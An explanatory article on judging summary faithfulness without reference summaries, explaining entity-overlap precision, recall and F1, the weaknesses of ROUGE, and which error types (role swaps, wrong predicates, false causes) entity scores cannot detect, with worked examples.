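# Judging whether a summary is faithful without a reference summary, and what entity-overlap scores miss

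## What does it mean to judge faithfulness without a reference summary?

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to shorten a text, the source document, while keeping its most important content. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency* (Cao, 2021) divides such programs into extractive ones, which select sentences or phrases from the source document and join them, and abstractive ones, which write new sentences. Extractive programs seldom introduce false statements because they copy their wording from the source. Abstractive programs, which include the large language models behind today's chatbots, can produce fluent sentences that the source does not support.

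A summary is faithful when its source document supports every statement in it. Researchers also call this factual consistency, and they often call unsupported statements hallucinations. Better models have made hallucinations rarer but have not eliminated them. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people check eight models' summaries of news, reports, medical papers and conversations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest faithfulness score in English, 89.4 out of 100. Checking by hand is slow because somebody has to read the source, so researchers have built automatic scores, or metrics.

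In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) write a reference-free metric as a function F(x, y) of the source document x and the summary y. Its value should be high when the summary has the wanted quality. They write H(x, y) for the score a human judge gives the same pair. A better metric follows H more closely.

A reference-based metric compares the summary being judged with a reference summary, or gold summary, which a person has written for the same source. The calculation usually doesn't use the source itself. The best-known example is ROUGE, a family of scores from the paper *ROUGE* (2004). These scores count the words and word sequences that a machine summary shares with human ones.

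A reference-free metric can use the same formula as a reference-based one, but it compares the summary with its source instead of a human-written summary. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) used the ROUGE formula to compare short hotel "highlights" with the hotel descriptions from which a language model had written them. The task had no single right answer, since the aim was about ten different highlights for each hotel. They also point out that references are expensive and can leak into the training data of the models under test.

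### Faithfulness, factuality and coverage

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that shows how faithfulness differs from truth. It uses a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, a British politician who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One program summarized the article as "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election". The article supports all of this, so the summary is faithful.

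The human-written summary of the same article placed the election in 2016. That date is factual, meaning true of the world, but unfaithful, because it appears nowhere in the article. If the article had misprinted the number of votes, a summary that repeated the misprint would have been faithful but false.

Researchers disagree on whether adding true information that is not in the source counts as a fault. Maynez and colleagues would allow it, arguing that good writers bring background knowledge to a summary. *MQAG* (2023), a metric based on multiple-choice questions, measures only agreement with the source. The dispute made little practical difference for the summarization programs of 2020, because more than 90% of the material they added from outside the source was wrong.

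Coverage, or whether the summary contains what is important in the source, is a separate matter. Goldsmith's opposition to a new runway at Heathrow airport is in the article, so a summary with only that fact would be faithful and true, but it would be a bad summary because it leaves out the nomination.

Summaries can score high on faithfulness and much lower on coverage. In the comparison by Min and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's English summaries scored 89.4 for faithfulness but only 52.7 for completeness, their name for coverage. In *SAUCE*, Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o summarise telephone conversations from transcripts full of machine transcription and translation errors. Coverage fell by nearly half compared with clean transcripts, while faithfulness stayed above 90%. GPT-4o wrote more generic summaries of the noisy transcripts, and vague statements are easy to support.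 As an extreme case, Maynez and colleagues note that a program that copies the first sentence of every article will look perfectly faithful. A faithfulness score is therefore a poor guide to overall quality unless coverage is measured too.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

A summary can be unfaithful by misusing material from the source, which is an intrinsic error, or by adding material the source lacks, which is an extrinsic error. One program made an intrinsic error when it summarized the Goldsmith article with a sentence about "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan and the office of mayor, but it describes Khan as Goldsmith's likely rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. Another program made an extrinsic error when it renamed the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith".

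Definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic errors vary. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) defines an intrinsic error as one that contradicts the source, such as moving a 2020 earthquake to 2015, and an extrinsic error as one that the source cannot confirm, such as a flood it never mentions. If errors are instead classified by where their material came from, a "2015" that appears nowhere in the source would more naturally be extrinsic. Under a broader usage, intrinsic errors contradict or recombine the source's content, and extrinsic errors add something that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

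This distinction matters for automatic checking because a program that looks for unfamiliar names may catch "Nigel", but the sentence about Khan contains no unfamiliar name. Maynez and colleagues examined four summarisation programs and found extrinsic errors in 63% to 72% of summaries and intrinsic errors in 17% to 20%.

### Precision, recall and F1

Many metrics use precision and recall, two measures from the study of search engines. Precision is the share of returned items that are right, and recall is the share of right items that were returned.

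Suppose a source document has eight key points. A summary of it makes five statements, of which four are correct and match a key point each, and one is invented. Precision is 4/5, or 0.8, and recall is 4/8, or 0.5. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3 ≈ 0.62

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A summary with one correct statement and nothing else would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.125. The ordinary average of those is 0.56, but F1 is 0.22.

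In this scheme, precision measures faithfulness and recall measures coverage, as *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) makes explicit. F1 is an awkward measure of faithfulness because it combines the two. An F1 of 0.62 could come from a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8, which would mean that half the statements in the summary were unsupported.

### Entailment

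One text entails another when the truth of the first makes the second true. Language technology uses a slightly looser standard than logic, requiring only that a person who read the first text would conclude that the second is most likely true. Entailment runs in one direction. "Goldsmith won 70% of the votes" entails "Goldsmith won most of the votes", but not the other way round.

Programs that test for entailment usually label a pair of texts as entailed, contradicted or neutral, where neutral means that the first text neither entails nor contradicts the second. Entailment by the source document is very close to the definition of faithfulness. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), which had people rate summaries for consistency, defines a consistent summary as one containing only statements that the source document entails. It is difficult to get a program to recognise entailment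 reliably, particularly across a long document.

### Agreement with human scores

To test a metric, researchers collect human scores for a set of summaries, run the metric on the same set and calculate the correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. At 1 the two sets of scores rise and fall together, at 0 they are unrelated, and below 0 the metric tends to give higher scores to summaries that people score lower. The Pearson coefficient measures how closely the scores fit a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients compare rankings.

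The correlation between metric scores and human scores can be calculated at two levels. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) defines both formally. The human-scored collection in *SummEval*, for example, covers 16 summarisation programs and 100 articles. For the system-level correlation, one averages each program's 100 metric scores and its 100 human scores, then correlates the 16 pairs of averages. For the summary-level correlation, one correlates the metric and human scores of each article's 16 summaries, then averages the 100 results.

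System-level figures help with choosing between programs. They can look good even when the metric is unreliable on individual summaries, because averaging over many articles cancels much of the noise. A reader judging whether a single summary is faithful needs the summary-level figure. Deutsch and colleagues found wide margins of uncertainty around the correlations of all the metrics they analysed, so neither figure should be trusted to the second decimal place.

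Papers also differ in how they name these correlations. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) calls the article-by-article average "sample-level" and uses "summary-level" for one correlation over the pooled summaries of all articles. Two papers can thus report "summary-level" results that are not comparable.

### Why a reference does not settle faithfulness

When a human-written reference summary is available, ROUGE can score a machine summary by measuring the words or word sequences the two share. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the result by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the machine summary gives precision. Papers commonly report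 the F1 of the two.

Suppose the reference is "The court fined the bank after the minister complained". The sentence "The court fined the minister after the bank complained" contains the same words, so it gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score of 1.0 and a ROUGE-2 score of 0.75. A correct paraphrase, "After a ministerial complaint, judges penalised the lender", shares only "after" and "the" with the reference and gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.24. As *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) explains, ROUGE gives every word the same weight, so a small change that reverses the meaning has little effect on the score. BERTScore, a later metric that compares words by meaning, scores paraphrases more fairly but still measures similarity to the reference.

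The same thing happens with real summaries. One program's summary of the Goldsmith article stated that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor, which gets his party, his first name and the event wrong. It scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, compared with 66.7 for the faithful summary.

A reference also reflects only one choice of what to include from the source. The Goldsmith article reports that 9,227 people voted in the Conservative contest and 87,884 in Labour's. A summary about the low turnout could be faithful but share little with a reference about the nomination. ROUGE would score it lower for its choice of content, which is at most a problem of coverage.

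The references themselves can also be unfaithful. XSum, a widely used collection of BBC articles, takes the introductory sentence of each article as the reference summary of the rest. The journalists wrote those sentences to introduce a story and felt free to add what they knew, including names and dates missing from the remaining text. In a sample of 500, Maynez and colleagues found that 76.9% of the references contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as unsupported. The figures for the four programs' summaries ranged from 73.1% to 79.3%, so by this measure the references were no more faithful than the machine output. In a typical example from *FEQA* (2020), the source mentions only a "Ms Wood", and the reference adds her first name, Leanne, and her position as leader of the party Plaid Cymru.

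References in CNN/DailyMail, another standard news collection, have different defects. Many contained links and teasers for other articles, which expert raters in the study by Fabbri and colleagues treated as hallucinations. The raters gave the references 4.47 out of 5 for consistency, less than they gave 14 of the 17 sets of machine summaries.

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) point out in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* that a metric that uses such references can raise a program's score for repeating the references' unsupported claims. The effect can be strong enough to reverse the ranking of systems. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) reports that system-level ROUGE-L scores calculated with the original XSum references correlated negatively with human ratings of faithfulness. The correlation became much more positive when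 the researchers replaced those references with summaries by freelance writers.

Better references therefore help, but there is little sign that they make ROUGE a measure of faithfulness. On individual XSum summaries, Maynez and colleagues found a correlation of 0.197 between ROUGE-1 and human faithfulness judgements, against 0.431 for an entailment score that used only the source. The most favourable evidence for ROUGE comes from Fabbri and colleagues, who had 11 references per article. They found a system-level correlation with consistency of 0.71 for ROUGE-3, which counts three-word sequences, but only 0.15 for ROUGE-L. They suggest that the ROUGE-3 figure is high because most of the programs copied heavily from the source, and copied text is usually faithful and also tends to share long word sequences with the references. The length of the copied passages, measured without any reference,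 had a correlation of 0.65. ROUGE is also a weak way to choose between programs with similar scores. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) found that its correlation with human judgements of quality is near zero for such programs.

### The available signals

Without a reference, the evidence has to come from the source document, the summary and sometimes the model that wrote it. Researchers use these signals:

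- Entity overlap is the share of the people, places, organisations and similar items in the summary that also occur in the source.
- Relation matching compares statements reduced to triples, such as "court – fined – bank", a method found in *A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization* (2026).
- Embedding similarity is the closeness of two texts after a neural network has converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
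- Entailment scores estimate how likely it is that the source entails the summary, or each statement in it.
- Question answering generates questions from the summary and checks whether the source yields the same answers.
- Language-model judges are general language models with a prompt asking whether the source supports the summary.
- The generating model's own probabilities show how likely it found each word it wrote, though Maynez and colleagues caution that unfaithful text can also get a reasonable likelihood.

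## How are entity precision, recall and F1 calculated?

Entity overlap is the easiest of these signals to compute, since it needs only a program that finds names and a rule for comparing them. In *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), Nan, Nallapati and colleagues proposed the scores that many later papers use. They wanted to detect entity hallucination, their term for a name in the summary that never appears in the source document. For example, a BBC article about coffee drinking described a study of people in Italy and the Netherlands. One machine summary compared them with people in the UK, which the article never mentioned.

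### Finding and matching the names

The calculation starts with a named-entity recogniser, a program that marks the names in a text and labels each with a type. Nan and colleagues ran spaCy, a widely used language-processing library, over the summary and kept seven types:

- people
- organisations
- countries, states and cities
- other locations, such as mountain ranges
- buildings, bridges and similar structures
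- national, religious or political groups
- named events, such as battles and hurricanes

The scores exclude dates, times and numerals because the same date or number can be written in many ways, which makes matching difficult. They therefore don't drop when a summary gives the wrong year for an election or doubles a death toll.

Next, the program looks for each of the summary's names in the source document, ignoring capitalization. A name counts as found if any word in it, or several words in a row, occurs anywhere in the source, so "Barack Obama" matches a source that has only "Obama". A single shared word doesn't count if it is a stop word, meaning a very common word such as "the". Otherwise, "the Netherlands" would match almost any article in English.

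### The four scores

Nan and colleagues write s for the source, h for the machine summary (the "hypothesis") and t for the reference summary (the "target"). N(h) and N(t) are the numbers of entities in the machine summary and the reference. N(h∩s) is the number of the machine summary's entities that have a match in the source, and N(h∩t) is the number that have a match in the reference. The scores are:

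Source precision = N(h∩s) / N(h)

Target precision = N(h∩t) / N(h)

Target recall = N(h∩t) / N(t)

Target F1 = the harmonic mean of target precision and target recall

Only source precision is reference-free. The other three, including F1, need a human-written summary.

The two kinds of score can differ widely, as they do for the coffee summary. Two of its three entities appear in the source, so its source precision is 2/3, or 0.67. The reference for the same article, "Researchers have identified a gene that appears to curb coffee consumption", names no person, place or organisation, so target precision is 0/3. Italy and the Netherlands count as misses even though both are in the article. Target recall is 0/0, which is undefined.

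Katwe and colleagues list the metric as reference-free and describe it as a single entity-overlap score, which fits source precision but not the F1. Xiao and Carenini (2022) separate the two in *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency*, using source precision to measure consistency and grouping the three target scores under "saliency", meaning how well the summary picks out what is important.

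To score a whole program, researchers average over many summaries. A micro average pools all the entities and calculates one fraction, while a macro average is the mean of the scores for each summary. Suppose one summary has a single entity, which is invented, and another has nine, all of them in the source. The micro average is 9/10, or 0.9, and the macro average is (0 + 1)/2, or 0.5. They differ because the micro average gives more weight to summaries with more names, while the macro average counts every summary equally. In the experiments by Nan and colleagues, the two were never more than a few points apart. A macro average also needs a rule for summaries without any names, whose precision is 0/0, and Nan and colleagues don't specify one.

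### False matches and missed matches

The matching rule is so lenient that some wrong names pass. An article about Hillary Clinton contains the word "Clinton", so a summary that names Bill Clinton instead still gets a perfect score. "Nigel Goldsmith", the invented name in the summary of the article about Zac Goldsmith, also passes. The shared word doesn't have to be a surname or even part of a name in the source. "Harvard University" counts as found in an article that mentions only Yale University, and "Bank of England" counts as found in an article about a river bank.

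The rule also misses true matches when two names for the same thing share no word. If the source has "United Kingdom" and the summary has "UK", the summary's score drops even though the name is correct. Some later metrics try to fix this. For example, the Entity Hallucination Index in *CHI* (2026) expands acronyms such as "WHO" before comparing names.

Nan and colleagues checked their procedure by hand on ten reference summaries from XSum, the BBC collection, and found no mistakes in recognition or matching. This is weak evidence, because XSum references have about two entities each, so the check covered only about twenty names. A procedure that got one name in ten wrong would still show no errors in a sample of twenty about 12% of the time. The rule also handles half-right names like "Nigel Goldsmith" badly, and journalists are less likely than a summarisation program to write them.

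### How many names in the references are missing from the source?

Nan and colleagues first applied source precision to the human-written references in three news collections. On the test sets, it was 96.6% for CNN/DailyMail, 90.5% for Newsroom and 79.3% for XSum. An average XSum reference had 2.08 entities, of which 1.64 had a match in the article, so about one in five had none. This is because XSum's references are the articles' own introductory sentences, which also explains the unsupported words that Maynez and colleagues counted.

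Other researchers measured the same references with different rules and found much lower figures. Xiao and Carenini required the recogniser to find the same entity in both texts. Srivastava, Bhat and Pedanekar (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, counted all 18 of spaCy's entity types, including the dates and numbers that Nan and colleagues left out, and reported the share of entities missing from the article. They divided each test set into four equal groups, and the table converts their figures to source precision and averages them over those groups.

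| Study | What counts as a match | XSum references | CNN/DailyMail references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nan and colleagues | Any part of the name, except a stop word, occurs in the source (seven entity types) | 79.3% | 96.6% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | The entity occurs in the source (18 types) | about 51% | about 89% |
| Xiao and Carenini | The recogniser finds the same entity in both texts | 39.9% | 80.4% |

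The matching rule explains only part of the gap between 79% and 40%. Xiao and Carenini probably also counted more types of entity, since they found 2.7 per XSum reference. All three studies found that XSum references contain far more unsupported names than CNN/DailyMail references do. But the percentages mean little without the rule used to calculate them, since a source precision of 80% in one paper may be worse than 60% in another.

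An experiment in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) shows that the matching rule can even change a study's conclusion. It tested whether word-frequency statistics can flag unsupported entities, using 985 entities from 500 machine summaries. The entities were labelled by string matching. The strict rule labelled an entity unsupported if its exact form, after normalisation, did not occur in the source. With this rule and all entity types, one statistic had an AUC of 0.373. AUC is the probability that a signal ranks a random unsupported entity above a random supported one, so 0.373 is worse than chance (0.5). With a more relaxed rule and only people, organisations and places, the same statistic reached 0.606.

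### The filtering experiment

Nan and colleagues suspected that summarisation programs learn to invent names from training examples whose references contain names missing from the source. To test this, they removed every reference sentence that had an unmatched entity, and dropped the article if no sentences were left. XSum references have only one sentence, so this cut its training set by about a third, from 203,540 articles to 135,155. CNN/DailyMail lost only 321 of its 287,112 training articles.

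They then trained BART, one of the strongest summarisation models of the time, on the original and the filtered data. Filtering raised source precision on XSum from 93.6% to 98.2%, so the share of names missing from the source fell by more than two thirds. The gains were smaller on Newsroom (97.0% to 98.0%) and CNN/DailyMail (99.4% to 99.9%) because there was less to correct. ROUGE scores hardly changed. Training the model to list the important names before writing the summary raised source precision on XSum to 99.0%, but ROUGE-1 fell by about two points.

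This is good evidence that invented names come partly from the training data. It is weaker evidence that filtering makes summaries faithful, because Nan and colleagues used the same matching rule to clean the data and to score the results, and had no one rate the summaries for faithfulness. They also tested only on articles whose references passed the filter, so BART's 93.6% cannot be compared with the 79.3% for the full set of references. Xiao and Carenini used stricter matching on the full XSum test set and found a source precision of 41.2% for PEGASUS, another leading model of the period, which is close to the 39.9% for the references it was trained on.

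In some of the published examples, the model trained on filtered data avoided inventing names. Its new coffee summary said that the desire to drink coffee may be encoded in our DNA, and mentioned no country. For an article about a strike by Indian pharmacists, the model trained on the original data had invented Delhi as the location. After filtering, the model wrote that the chemists would strike in India "on Wednesday". This removed the false location, but the score does not cover the new date, so it would be the same if the strike were on another day.

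Nan and colleagues distinguished invented names from false relations between real names. They called false relations "much harder to identify" and left them to future work.

### F1 with the source in place of the reference

Some later papers calculate recall and F1 against the source as well, which makes all the scores reference-free. Source recall is the share of the source's entities that the summary mentions, and source F1 is the harmonic mean of source precision and source recall.

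Suppose the source has n different entities and the summary has k, of which m are in the source. Precision is m/k and recall is m/n. Putting these into the formula for F1 and simplifying gives:

Source F1 = 2m / (n + k)

A summary with no invented names has m = k, the largest value m can take. If k is no larger than n, the highest possible F1 for a summary with k entities is therefore 2k/(n + k), which is below 1 unless the summary mentions every entity in the source.

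For a source with 20 entities, the scores of three possible summaries are:

| Entities in the summary | Of which invented | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The only summary without an invented name has the lowest F1. The second row could be the first summary with six more names added, four of them invented, and its F1 would still be higher. Adding a name raises F1 on average whenever the chance that it is in the source is greater than m/(n + k), which is half the current F1. For the summary with four entities this threshold is 1/6, so a program that added names at random would improve its score as long as slightly more than one in six were in the source.

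Real articles usually have more than 20 entities, so the maximum F1 is lower. Xiao and Carenini counted an average of 27.9 entities in an XSum article and 2.7 in its reference summary. With those counts, even a completely faithful summary could score at most 0.18. The limit is 0.24 for CNN/DailyMail, which averages 42.8 entities per article and 5.9 per summary, and 0.07 for a collection of scientific papers, which averages 157.5 per paper and 6.0 per abstract.

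Published results show this effect. *Entity-driven Fact-aware Abstractive Summarization of Biomedical Literature* (Alambo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports source precision, recall and F1 for five models that summarised medical papers. When the models received only the paper as input, recall was always below 10%, so F1 stayed between 9% and 16% although precision ranged from 34% to 64%. Among the models in their standard form, BigBird had the highest F1, 14.6%, with a precision of 34.3%, while BART had the lowest F1, 10.3%, with a precision of 58.6%. Choosing by F1 would therefore have favoured BigBird, even though about two in three of the names in its summaries were unsupported, compared with about two in five for BART.

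Alambo and colleagues also trained versions of each model with extra information about the entities in a paper and with facts from medical databases. For BART, this raised precision from 58.6% to 61.6% but lowered recall from 5.6% to 4.7% and F1 from 10.3% to 8.8%. The change therefore reduced invented names as measured by precision, but made the summaries worse as measured by F1.

### What recall rewards

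*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) argues that precision alone rewards a model for saying as little as possible, which is a good reason to measure recall too. In its tests on Formula 1 racing and weather, where a complete list of the relevant facts existed, the ranking of the models reversed once they had to cover those facts as well as avoid errors.

Such a list rarely exists for an ordinary document, and the names in the source are a poor substitute because most of them don't belong in a summary. Xiao and Carenini estimate that only about 10% of the entities in a CNN/DailyMail article, and 1.5% of those in a scientific paper, are worth including. A summary should leave out the other 90% or more, but each omission lowers its source recall.

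In practice, longer summaries therefore score higher on source recall. *Context Compression Is Not One Thing* (2026) compared ways of shortening text by measuring the share of named entities each kept from a telegraphic version of the passage. Prose summaries 1.59 times as long as the telegraphic version kept a median of 78.2% of its entities. Cutting the same summaries off at the telegraphic version's length lowered the median to 49.7%. The sample had only ten passages, but the shorter length certainly caused the drop, since nothing else had changed.

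A high recall can also mean that a program has barely summarised the text. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) used source recall, under the name "entity coverage", to compare OpenAI's GPT-5 models as summarisers of student essays. GPT-5 scored 0.94, but its summaries were on average 89% as long as the essays. Coverage was lower for the essays with the highest grades. These were also the longest, so more of them had to be shortened to fit the 512-token limit (a token is a word or part of a word).

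Recall against a reference summary instead measures whether the program chose the same entities as the person who wrote the reference, so a long list of minor names gains little. Lin and Zeldes (2024), in *GUMsley*, used the target scores explicitly for this purpose on 12 kinds of English text, from news to fiction. They identified the entities by hand, included things without proper names, and counted each entity once however often the summary mentioned it. The average target F1 of OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading model at the time, rose from 0.50 to 0.59 when the prompt included three entities that the human summary mentioned. The hint helped it choose the same subjects as the human writer, but target F1 does not measure whether GPT-4's statements about them were true. Lin and Zeldes used a separate entailment score for factual accuracy.

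Neither kind of recall measures faithfulness, since a summary can mention every name in the source and still be entirely false. Recall is still useful alongside precision because it can help show whether a program makes few errors only because its summaries contain few names.

### Entity scores in recent work

Researchers still use entity scores in 2026, mostly alongside other measures. *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026) reports source precision and an entailment score called SummaC for summaries of Indian court judgments, where a wrong name can be serious. Two extractive programs scored 100 on both measures, as expected, because they copy whole sentences. For T5, an abstractive model, further training on legal text raised source precision from 65.3 to 83.8 and the entailment score from 67.9 to 81.8.

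In that study, the gaps between models were larger on source precision than on entailment. Before the additional training, Gemma-2, a small model from Google, scored 64.8 on entailment, only three points below T5, but 47.0 on source precision, 18 points below T5. GPT-4, tested on 50 judgments, scored well above both on source precision, at 76.4, but only slightly above them on entailment, at 69.2. Reporting only one score would have hidden these differences, and neither score alone can show which model's summaries were more faithful.

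The source-side F1 also appears in composite metrics. One of the five terms in the Entity Hallucination Index is 2|I∩G| / (|I| + |G|), where I is the set of entities in the source and G is the set in the generated summary. This equals 2m/(n + k), so the term has the same upper limit and rises in the same way when a summary mentions more names.

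## Which errors leave an entity score unchanged?

An entity score depends only on the names in a summary, so it cannot detect false relations, however well the program finds names. Nan and colleagues left these errors to future work.

### The invariance argument

Let E(y) be the set of named entities in a summary y. An entity score uses the summary only through this set, so it has the form f(x, E(y)), where x is the source document. Suppose y₁ and y₂ summarise the same source and name the same entities. Then E(y₁) = E(y₂), and therefore:

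f(x, E(y₁)) = f(x, E(y₂))

The two summaries get the same score even if one is faithful and the other is false.

The argument holds whatever the formula for f, so it applies to precision, recall, F1 and any combination of them, including one learned by a neural network. It also applies to scores that count repeated mentions, provided each name appears the same number of times in both summaries.

Better entity recognition doesn't help, because even a perfect recogniser would find the same names in both summaries. Real recognisers make mistakes that depend on the surrounding words, so they might find a name in one summary and miss it in the other. The scores would then differ, but for a reason unrelated to which summary is true.

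Errors that leave the names unchanged limit how accurate an entity score can be. Suppose a researcher takes 100 faithful summaries and edits a copy of each to introduce a false statement without changing the names. Both versions get the same score, so any rule that accepts summaries above a certain score must accept both or reject both. The rule is therefore right about exactly one summary in each pair, which makes it 50% accurate, no better than chance.

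Source precision depends only on whether each name in the summary occurs in the source, so it doesn't change when an error replaces one of the source's names with another. Source F1 doesn't change either, as long as the summary still has the same number of different names.

### One source and six false summaries

Take this invented source document:

> Minister Ana Silva said Norbank would buy Eurofin. Norbank's chief, Erik Dahl, denied that jobs would be lost.

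It names two people and two companies. The table assumes that the recogniser finds all four.

| Summary | What is wrong | Source precision | Source F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Silva said Norbank would buy Eurofin. | Nothing | 3/3 = 1 | 0.86 |
| Erik Dahl said Norbank would buy Eurofin. | Wrong speaker | 3/3 = 1 | 0.86 |
| Ana Silva said Eurofin would buy Norbank. | Buyer and target swapped | 3/3 = 1 | 0.86 |
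| Ana Silva said Norbank had bought Eurofin. | Planned event reported as done | 3/3 = 1 | 0.86 |
| Ana Silva said Norbank would buy Eurofin because no jobs would be lost. | Invented cause | 3/3 = 1 | 0.86 |
| Norbank's chief, Erik Dahl, confirmed that jobs would be lost. | Denial turned into confirmation | 2/2 = 1 | 0.67 |
| Erik Dahl said Eurofin would buy Norbank, and Ana Silva confirmed that jobs would be lost. | Both statements | 4/4 = 1 | 1.00 |

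The summaries with the swapped companies, the completed purchase and the invented cause contain the same entities as the faithful one, so no entity score can distinguish them from it. The summary with the wrong speaker names Dahl instead of Silva. If the reference summary mentions only Silva, this error lowers target precision, but a true statement about Dahl would lower it too.

The summary in which Dahl falsely confirms the job losses has a lower F1 only because it contains fewer names. The true version, in which Dahl denies them, also gets 0.67. The last summary mentions everybody and gets both statements wrong, yet it has the highest F1 in the table.

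The four names can fill "X buys Y" in 12 ways (four choices for X, then three for Y). Only "Norbank buys Eurofin" agrees with the source, but all 12 sentences have a source precision of 1. A program that also checked entity types could reject the six sentences in which Y is a person, but five false ones would remain, such as "Erik Dahl buys Eurofin".

In general, n entities allow n(n − 1) such sentences for each verb. An XSum article has about 28 entities by Xiao and Carenini's count, so it allows 756 for each verb. Most of these would be absurd, and a summarisation program would almost never write them. We can see from this number how little the score rules out. We would need experiments to learn how often programs make such mistakes.

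### Seven types of error

Researchers often describe these mistakes with the seven error types from *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021), a classification developed for labelling machine summaries. FRANK is the paper's collection of labelled summaries. Part of the classification comes from frame semantics, which describes an event by its predicate (an action or relation, usually a verb), its main participants and its circumstances. The examples below apply the seven types to the Norbank source.

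| FRANK type | What is wrong | Example | Does source precision fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate error | The action or relation | Norbank would sue Eurofin. | No |
| Entity error | A main participant or its attributes | Eurofin would buy Norbank. | Only if the wrong name is missing from the source |
| Circumstance error | Time, place, manner or modality (for example, whether an event is planned or certain) | Norbank had bought Eurofin. | Only if the summary adds a place or other name missing from the source |
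| Coreference error | A pronoun or similar reference points to the wrong thing, or to nothing | Ana Silva said Norbank would buy Eurofin. She denied that jobs would be lost. | No |
| Discourse link error | The order of statements or the causal link between them | Norbank would buy Eurofin because no jobs would be lost. | No |
| Out-of-article error | The information is not in the source | Norbank would buy Eurofin at a low price. | Only if the addition contains a name missing from the source |
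| Grammatical error | The sentence is too garbled to have a clear meaning | Norbank Eurofin would the buy. | No |

FRANK's "entity errors" include swaps between two participants, unlike the "entity hallucinations" of Nan and colleagues. "Eurofin would buy Norbank" is therefore an entity error, although it contains no invented entity. If a study using FRANK's types reports a high rate of entity errors, an entity check would not necessarily find them.

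FRANK's own example of an entity error also uses only entities that appear in the source. The source reports that the FDA, the US medicines regulator, approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019 and that a COVID-19 vaccine was still in trials. In the incorrect sentence, the FDA approves the COVID-19 vaccine.

Adding dates to the list of entity types would not solve the problem either. In FRANK's example of a circumstance error, the summary wrongly dates the approval of the Ebola vaccine to 2014. The source gives 2014 as the year of the outbreak, so a check for dates that don't appear in the source would miss the error.

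More recent work still uses these types. *InFi-Check* (2026), a project on fact-checking the output of language models, classifies predicate, entity, circumstance, coreference and discourse link errors as intrinsic. It creates its entity-error examples by swapping entities. Classifying entity errors as intrinsic fits role swaps but not invented names.

People who check summaries by marking wrong entities also have no way to record a mistake in a verb, an adjective or an ordinary noun, as Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*. In the source text of their example, Philips sells more than 250,000 units on Amazon, and the police investigate Philips for a month and conclude that it may continue to operate. In the false summary, the sales are a record, and the police investigate Amazon and order it to stop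 operating.

A human annotator could mark "Amazon" as wrong but would have no entity to mark for the record or the police order. An overlap score would miss even the wrong company, because Amazon is the only name in the summary and it occurs in the source, so source precision is 1/1.

### How often each type occurs

Pagnoni and colleagues had three people check every sentence of 2,250 machine summaries. They found at least one factual error in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries. The programs that wrote the summaries dated from about 2015 to 2020, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

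The most frequent error types were entity and coreference errors in CNN/DailyMail, and out-of-article and entity errors in XSum. XSum summaries had no coreference or discourse link errors because each summary was a single sentence, and FRANK uses those types only for mistakes in how statements connect.

These frequencies cannot show exactly how many errors an entity check would miss, because the annotators used the same label for role swaps and invented names. The labels are also uncertain. Even when all three annotators agreed that a sentence was wrong, they agreed only moderately on the type of error, with a kappa of 0.39 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

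Both groups of researchers tested BART on CNN/DailyMail, so their results give a rough estimate of how many of its errors leave source precision unchanged. Nan and colleagues found a match in the article for 99.4% of the names in BART's summaries. If those summaries have about six names each, as the references do, at most about 4% of them contained an unmatched name. Pagnoni and colleagues found factual errors in 27% of BART's summaries. The studies used different selections of articles, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that most of BART's errors did not affect source precision.

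BART and BERTSum, which were pretrained on large amounts of general text, made fewer predicate, entity and circumstance errors than older models. Coreference and discourse link errors, which an entity check doesn't detect, made up a larger share of their remaining errors.

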